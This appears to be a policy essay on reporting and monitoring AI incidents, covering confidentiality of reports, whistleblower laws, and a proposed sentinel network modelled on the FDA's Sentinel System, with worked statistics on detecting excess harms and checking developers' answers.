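Companies' own publications can be much more detailed, but most have been about other people's misconduct. In its late-2025 index, the Future of Life Institute listed eight OpenAI reports since February 2024 about malicious uses of its models, such as covert influence campaigns. Anthropic and Google had published similar reports. A company has little to fear from reporting that its staff caught someone else misusing its models, but reporting that its chatbot gave dangerous advice is far more likely to lead to a lawsuit.

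The index found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. For three Chinese developers, it cited national rules that require companies to report unlawful content to the authorities. Anthropic and Google had made some commitments to inform governments about models reaching dangerous levels of capability, but these did not cover harm that had already occurred.

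A company with no public framework may still have had an internal one. The index came out before any of the state reporting laws took effect and before OpenAI published its framework in September 2026. It is therefore better evidence of how little information companies volunteered before those laws and the incidents of 2026 put pressure on them.

### How much should be secret

Hoefer notes that a candid report may set out exactly what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to prove. If every report became public, lawyers would have a strong reason to make them as vague as possible. Details of an unrepaired flaw could also help attackers. The California Legislature justified its exemption by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

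California's exemption stops the public, including journalists, from obtaining a developer's incident report from the state, but nothing in the act stops a plaintiff from demanding the developer's own copy in a lawsuit. The developer therefore still faces much of the legal risk, so the exemption encourages candour less than it seems to.

Arnold and Llerena make a good case for openness. After OpenAI announced the attack during its test, outside experts and some employees of OpenAI and its competitors quickly asked how secure the test environment had been, what instructions the agents had received and whether there had been earlier warnings. Other companies may need to fix the same flaws. If a report stays in a state agency with little authority to act on it, the developer has done the work of writing it but society benefits little.

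Most of the security argument is about timing and technical detail. Once a company has fixed a flaw, a regulator could publish the company's name, the dates, the harm and the type of failure, but keep logs and attack methods confidential. *Beyond Predictable Paths* proposes a similar approach, with different levels of detail for the public, people who need to reproduce the failure, and courts.

Lawmakers could deal with the litigation problem by barring the use of the report itself as evidence in suits for damages, much as American law does with the NTSB's conclusions about a crash. Victims would still need access to the underlying logs and emails. Otherwise a company could protect damaging evidence by attaching it to a report.

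### Employees who break the silence

Whistleblowers make it more likely that an incident will be discovered, particularly when it has left no trace outside the company. California's SB 53 bans frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This new protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or managers and certain colleagues within the company, but not to journalists or victims.

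If an employee proves in court that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports and brief their officers and directors on those reports at least every quarter, except that anyone accused in a report is not briefed on it. These briefings make it harder for leaders to claim that they did not know about a reported problem.

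But the protection applies only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who notices that a chatbot recommends fatal doses would probably not qualify. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees who report a violation of law, but it may not help if the company has broken no law.

New York's law is weaker still, because legislators removed its whistleblower protections during negotiations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois amended its Whistleblower Act to ban retaliation against people who in good faith disclose violations of its AI law, BillTrack50 reports.

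*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) recommends going further by allowing anonymous tips and paying financial rewards. Money played a role in 27% of the cases it examined, although rewards were rarely available. It suggests paying AI whistleblowers a share of the resulting penalty, perhaps close to the 10% to 30% that two US financial regulators pay. A 30% share of a penalty under California's law would be at most $300,000, which may not persuade a well-paid researcher to risk a career.

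Congress could protect employees in every state. Wiblin wrote in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (December 2026) that he saw signs that whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting to Congress might win supermajorities there. Congress would need two thirds of both houses to override a presidential veto of either measure.

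## Sentinel networks that query data where it is held

Under passive reporting, others learn of a failure only if a victim, company or whistleblower decides to report it. Medicine has relied on passive reporting for decades, and the results were poor enough that the United States built an alternative. Active surveillance searches existing records for harm, on a schedule or on request. A sentinel network is active surveillance in which many organisations keep their own records, answer the same question about them, and return only summary results.

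### What passive reporting misses in medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, keeps a database called MAUDE for reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving devices. Manufacturers must report all three. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions, and individual doctors and patients have no duty to report. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, notes that manufacturers submit almost 97% of all reports. Nearly a third arrive late, most of those by more than six months.

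In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) looked for reports about 823 AI devices and found 943 from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. We can't tell from these counts whether those two are the most dangerous, because nobody knows how often people used each device, and the two makers may report more diligently than others, as Tesla did with car crashes.

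Many of the reports also lack basic facts:

| Field | Missing from AI device reports | Missing from device reports in general |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the event | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 65% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The paper gives 73% for the second row, but its counts, 610 of 943, come to 65%. Without a place or a date, an investigator can hardly find the patient's record or work out which software version was running.

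The form is part of the problem, because it offers only three categories: malfunction, injury and death. An AI tool can get worse without any event that a doctor would call a malfunction. Price gives the example of software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its performance fell sharply in 2020 because the pandemic changed which patients were in hospital. Even death, the simplest category, was unreliable. Babic and colleagues found two reports filed as deaths, and in both the family had given no reason to think the device was involved.

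*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how many problems never reach the database. The researchers examined 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, 43 of which had been recalled. They searched for reports in MAUDE and for safety notices in 18 European countries, and found neither for 22 of the recalled devices, about half. Some makers may have found the fault themselves before it affected a patient, and a search by product name can miss reports that spell the name differently. Still, a regulator who relied on the reports alone might have had no warning about these devices.

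Even complete incident reports would not give the rate at which AI harms patients relative to their exposure to it. *From model failure to system harm* finds no single estimate of this rate in the research literature.

### How the Sentinel System answers a question

In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system that would look for harm from medical products instead of waiting for reports. The FDA began work in 2008 and officially launched the full Sentinel System in February 2016. Its data comes mainly from insurance claims, the bills that doctors, hospitals and pharmacies send to insurers. FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access* and Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) describe how it works:

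1. Each data partner, such as the insurers Aetna and Humana, converts its own records into a common format, in which every partner's tables have the same structure. Software checks more than 900 features of the converted data and lists errors for the partner to fix.
2. The FDA and a coordinating centre, led by the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute, turn a question into a program. The program specifies which patients to include, which drug they took, which diagnosis counts as harm, and how soon after the drug it must appear.
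3. The centre sends the same program to the partners, and each runs it on its own computers.
4. The partners return summary results without names, and the centre combines them into a report.

The FDA never has direct access to the partners' records and keeps no copy of them.

As of April 2024, the network covered 371 million patient identifiers and 128.7 million people whose insurance was still generating new data. The first number exceeds the US population, probably because people who change insurers get a new identifier, so the second better indicates how many people the FDA can follow at any time.

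This design avoids two weaknesses of passive reporting. The pharmacy's bill and the hospital's bill exist even if nobody suspects the drug. The records also include patients who took the drug and stayed well, so researchers can calculate how often patients who take it are hospitalized.

### What Sentinel has found and what it cannot see

One Sentinel study began with a published case report of severe low blood sugar in an infant taking nadolol, one of a class of heart drugs called beta-blockers. A single case could not show how common the problem was or how many children took these drugs, often for unapproved uses, so the FDA used Sentinel to find out both. It then approved new warnings for the whole class about low blood sugar in children and in people who cannot describe their symptoms. The FDA also relied on passive reports, other published cases and poison centre data in making this decision.

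Sentinel can also provide evidence against a suspected risk. In 2019, data from a pregnancy registry suggested that babies exposed to two drugs for sleepiness, modafinil and armodafinil, had more heart defects than expected, but the registry contained few cases. Two Sentinel analyses found no such association. From 2022 to 2024, 17 studies helped the FDA conclude that it did not need to act. Voluntary reports cannot support that kind of conclusion, because harms may have gone unreported.

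Changes to drug labels are much rarer than analyses. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a December meeting with drug companies, lists 784 completed analyses since 2016, 12 labelling changes and one product withdrawal. Many analyses only described how people use a drug and were never meant to lead to a decision.

Sentinel can also search for harms that nobody has thought of. Software compares the rates of thousands of diagnoses after people take a drug and flags any that are unusually high. So far two such alerts have led to further investigation, and the FDA closed both at an early stage. Most of the other alerts were for side effects already known from clinical trials. The method can therefore find real side effects, but it has not yet found an important one that was previously unknown.

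The FDA also records why Sentinel's main system could not study a safety concern. Leaving out concerns about pregnancy, these were some of the reasons from 2022 to 2024, with what would be the equivalent for a chatbot or agent:

| Reason | Concerns affected | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks laboratory results or similar clinical data | 60 | The log shows the advice but not what the user did next |
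| Billing codes cannot identify the condition | 43 | No agreed label for the failure |
| Patients not followed for long enough | 25 | The developer deletes the log after 30 days |
| Needs a link to another data source | 21 | The harm is in a hospital, bank or police record |
| No record of over-the-counter medicines | 9 | People run open-weight models on their own computers |

A concern can appear in more than one row. Money and negotiation can solve some of these problems. For example, linking the network to the national death index raised the number of records with a cause of death from 4.2 million to nearly 82.4 million. Other problems are close to permanent, such as tracking medicines that people buy without a prescription, which the FDA thinks the present system is unlikely ever to be able to do.

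The FDA now plans to give up the distributed design. It told drug companies in November 2025 that the next version, Sentinel 3.0, would move the data to a central platform that staff across the agency could use to run analyses themselves instead of paying contractors. FDA's *Sentinel 3.0_2026 Updated Market Research* (2026), published in March, describes a plan for a data broker to license records and deliver them to a government-owned platform. Later that month the agency awarded Harvard Pilgrim a temporary contract to support the present system, so the change was not imminent (FDA's *Award for Sentinel System Bridge Contract Services* (2026)).

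A central database is easier to run, and it lets the regulator inspect the records instead of trusting a summary. Insurance claims suit this approach because they are already standardised and fairly easy to strip of names. Chat logs are harder to centralise because they contain whatever people typed, and the dispute over 20 million ChatGPT conversations showed that removing every identifying detail can make them useless. Leaving the text where it is remains the better starting point for AI.

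### Checking repeatedly without raising false alarms

A regulator that wants to catch a new harm after ten cases instead of a thousand has to check the data as they come in. Sentinel's standard tools include a method for this called sequential monitoring, which compares the number of cases observed with the number expected from past experience. Sentinel has demonstrated the method on COVID-19 treatments.

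Suppose that analysts would expect 4 cases of a side effect by now, given how many people have taken a drug, but the partners have found 10. One common measure of the excess is the log-likelihood ratio. For c observed cases and m expected ones, with c above m, it is

LLR = c ln(c/m) − (c − m).

The log-likelihood ratio here is 10 × ln(2.5) − 6, or about 3.16. Because e to the power of 3.16 is about 24, 10 cases are about 24 times as likely if the true rate is 2.5 times the expected rate as they are if it equals the expected rate.

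Whether 3.16 should trigger an alarm depends on how often the analysts look. Suppose they accept up to a 5% chance of a false alarm. If they look only once, when 4 cases are expected, they can raise the alarm at 9 cases, which gives a ratio of 2.30. A harmless drug would produce 9 or more cases about 2% of the time. A threshold of 8 would be too low, because a harmless drug would reach it slightly over 5% of the time.

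If the analysts instead recalculate after every new case, each calculation is another opportunity for a chance cluster to set off an alarm. With the threshold still at 2.30, a harmless drug has about an 11% probability of setting off an alarm before the expected number of cases reaches 4. To bring that probability back to 5%, the analysts have to raise the threshold to about 3.25.

| When analysts check | Threshold for a 5% limit | Result for 10 cases against 4 expected (3.16) |
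|---|---|---|
| Once, when 4 cases are expected | 2.30 | Alarm |
| After every case | 3.25 | Just short of an alarm |

Frequent checks therefore have a drawback, but usually a small one. An eleventh case at this point would push the ratio to 4.13, well over the stricter threshold. Analysts who check constantly will normally spot a large excess long before a single planned check would. They have to decide in advance how long to continue, because longer monitoring requires an even higher threshold.

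An alarm shows only that there are more cases than expected. If a news story prompts doctors to start looking for a side effect, diagnoses will rise even though the drug has not become more dangerous. The expected number can also be wrong.

### A sentinel network for AI

Researchers have already proposed connecting AI companies' records with evidence of harm. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argued in 2024 that governments should help combine information about how people use AI systems with information about incidents and their effects. Mengesha and colleagues proposed a framework in which analysts measure harm and exposure separately. Sentinel is a possible model for putting these ideas into practice.

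The core partners would be the developers and cloud hosts that run models. They can count both conversations and failures. Deployers would add records of what happened next, such as an agent's payment or a customer's complaint. Hospitals could contribute records of poisonings and injuries if staff asked patients whether they had followed a chatbot's advice and recorded the answers in a standard way.

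All participants would need to record events in a shared format. At a minimum, it should include the date, model version, type of product, kind of failure, severity, and whether a person has confirmed the case. Each failure must be defined precisely enough for different companies to apply the definition in the same way. For example, "recommended more than twice the maximum dose on the medicine's label" might be precise enough, but "dangerous medical advice" would not be. To avoid double counting when a conversation passes through both a deployer and a cloud host, the host should count it and the deployer should add the outcome under the same request number.

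The network would also need to measure exposure by model version, because developers replace models every few months and an average over several versions can hide a problem in one of them. For overdose advice, exposure would include only conversations about medicine doses.

As an invented example, suppose that an old version of a model recommended an overdose in 20 of 2 million conversations about doses, or one in 100,000. A new version then handles 400,000 such conversations in three places:

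| Where the new version ran | Conversations about doses | Expected cases | Cases found | Chance of at least this many if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | 250,000 | 2.5 | 5 | 11% |
| Cloud host A | 100,000 | 1 | 3 | 8% |
| Cloud host B | 50,000 | 0.5 | 2 | 9% |
| All three | 400,000 | 4 | 10 | 0.8% |

Each company's evidence of a problem is weak enough that the company could reasonably attribute it to chance, but the combined numbers are hard to dismiss.

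The result is less certain than it looks, because the expected number of cases is based on only 20 earlier ones. Those 20 are consistent with a true rate of 1.5 in 100,000. At that rate, analysts should have expected 6 cases, and the log-likelihood ratio drops to 1.11. A network would need a long record of ordinary failures before analysts could put much trust in its alarms.

The partners' staff would also have to confirm the cases. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations would produce about 400 false alerts here, so staff would have to read roughly 410 conversations to find the 10 real cases. This would take one person a few days, which is manageable because the question is narrow.

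Timing would be much harder than in medicine. Sentinel holds records going back to 2000, so the FDA can ask a question today about a drug that people took years ago. OpenAI and Anthropic keep much of their business traffic for only about 30 days. An AI network would have to run its standard queries at least monthly and keep the counts after the companies deleted the text. This would let it track known kinds of failure for years, but it would have no data to answer questions that nobody thought of before the text was deleted. Grouping conversations automatically, as Anthropic's Clio does, could help the partners notice new kinds of failure while the text still exists.

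### Who may ask, and what they may learn

The FDA decides most of what Sentinel studies, but others have some access. A foundation linked to the agency runs a programme that lets drug companies query part of the network. The FDA also publishes the results of its analyses, and anyone can download Sentinel's software and run it on their own data if the data is in Sentinel's format.

An AI network would need tighter control over questions, because the records are more revealing. A regulator could ask how often a model recommends overdoses, but police might ask how many users in one town had discussed a protest, and a company could try to learn what its competitors' customers do. An independent body should therefore approve each question and publish it with the answer, delaying publication only until any urgent flaw has been fixed.

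Returning only totals does not fully protect users' privacy. If one query finds 41 people in a district who discussed suicide, and a second query that leaves out one small employer finds 40, whoever ran both learns that one person at that employer discussed suicide. The approving body would have to compare each new query with earlier ones, and partners should refuse to return very small counts for narrow groups. In the overdose example, the three companies could still report counts of 5, 3 and 2, because thousands of people asked about doses.

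A standing query would also help with a gap in the reporting laws, which may never require a report from a company that doesn't look for incidents. A partner that receives a specific question has to look. If it answers "none" when the true number is 10, it can't later claim that it was never asked.

### What if the developer gives a false answer?

Sentinel's partners have little reason to lie, because an insurer does not make the drugs it pays for and would rather not pay for the injuries they cause. An AI developer would have more reason to lie, since it would be answering questions about its own product and an honest answer might lead to a recall or a lawsuit. Sentinel's 900 data checks test for errors and anomalies, but a partner could produce deliberately false numbers that passed them.

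A developer could suppress the alarm in the overdose example in two ways. Leaving out two of the 10 cases would lower the ratio from 3.16 to 1.55. Reporting all 10 but counting 800,000 relevant conversations instead of 400,000 would double the expected number of cases to 8 and lower the ratio to 0.23. The second method is more effective. It is also harder to spot, because whether a conversation is "about doses" is partly a matter of judgement, so checks need to cover the conversation count as well as the cases.

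Investigators could check a developer's answers with seeded test cases. They would open ordinary accounts, create conversations that meet the definition of an event, and see whether the developer's answer includes them. Chocron and colleagues propose something similar, planting invented reference codes to trace an agent. If the developer omits a share q of events at random, the chance that all k test cases appear in its answer is (1 − q)ᵏ. With 20 test cases, a developer that omits a fifth of events has only about a 1% chance of passing. One that omits 5% would pass 36% of the time, and investigators would need 59 test cases to have a 95% chance of catching it.

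Investigators can test whether a developer finds reports of harm by writing the user's side of a conversation, for example by saying that a relative is in hospital after taking the dose the chatbot suggested. They can do this even though they can't make a model recommend an overdose on demand. They would have to avoid stories that might lead to a police visit. A more basic weakness is that test cases reveal only careless or indiscriminate omissions. A developer that removed only the few cases in which a family had hired a lawyer would still pass. It might also learn to recognise the test accounts, which tend to be new and have little other activity.

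A deployer has its own log of the requests it sent and the answers it received, which the network could use to check a developer's count. The deployer could pick 200 events that meet the definition and give their request numbers to the network's coordinating centre, which would check how many the developer had counted. If the developer had counted 170, its answer would cover about 85% of that deployer's events. The missing 30 would not prove dishonesty, because the developer may have applied the definition differently or already deleted the text. The centre could then ask the developer about those specific requests.

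This works best for agents, because the systems they act on also keep logs, and a deployer's bills give an independent count of its total use. It can't check a developer's own consumer app, because there is no separate deployer. Users could donate their saved chats, as some have done for the AI Observatory, but that collection is too small to check counts of rare failures. Deployers may also have reasons to protect their supplier, particularly if they could be sued over the same event.

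An auditor with access to the raw logs could rerun the query and compare the results. The auditor should also get a list of every system where the developer stores conversations, because an incomplete search can look like a complete one. When Anthropic and OpenAI first gathered transcripts of their test incidents for METR, both sets were incomplete, though neither company appears to have hidden anything. If the developer had sent a daily hash of its log to an outsider, the auditor could also tell whether anyone had edited old entries.

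Audits are the strongest of the three checks, and the only one that can test the exposure figures for a consumer app. They are also the most expensive and intrusive, so they would have to be occasional. It would be sensible to run test cases all year, match records wherever a deployer has them, and use any discrepancies to decide when to send in the auditors. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, who would be well placed to do these audits, although nothing announced so far would have them check answers to a regulator's questions.

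Penalties for false answers would also help, and the European Commission can already penalize developers of general-purpose models who answer its information requests falsely. If it sent several developers the same well-defined question every month, it would have something close to a sentinel network without a new law. However, the network would cover only developers, and the Commission would have no independent check on their answers.

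None of these checks can recover an event that no system recorded. The network would not cover zero-retention customers or people who run open-weight models on their own machines, much as Sentinel does not cover over-the-counter medicines.

### What exists today

Health care has taken the first steps towards shared monitoring of AI. In 2025 the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, was building a national registry of medical AI models and planned to add results from everyday use. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*, 11 founding health systems, including the Cleveland Clinic and Kaiser Permanente, were choosing common measures so that a hospital could compare how the same model performs in different places. The registry would share results that hospitals choose to produce, whereas all partners in a sentinel network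 answer a question that somebody else has asked.

Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic medical records, already pools data from many hospitals in a system called Cosmos, which uses the records of similar patients to predict how a patient will fare. Only Epic customers that contribute data can use it. Price sees it as an example of learning across health systems, but objects that one company benefits most.

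The main obstacle in hospitals is money. Price points out that insurers rarely pay for continuous monitoring, so poorer hospitals can't afford it and richer ones have little reason to do it. He suggests that Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, could pay hospitals for using AI on condition that they share data on how well it works. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use, including how to detect a gradual decline.

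No sentinel network appears to exist for general-purpose AI. The closest example is Anthropic's 2026 pilot with three outside research teams, but it involved only one developer and gave the researchers no independent way to check the answers. Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information about serious threats, but they do not answer a common query about everyday failures.

The data is becoming more scattered as OpenAI and Anthropic develop safeguards that leave business customers holding the text of their conversations. To count a particular failure across those customers, a regulator would first need them to agree on a common format and a way to run the same query.
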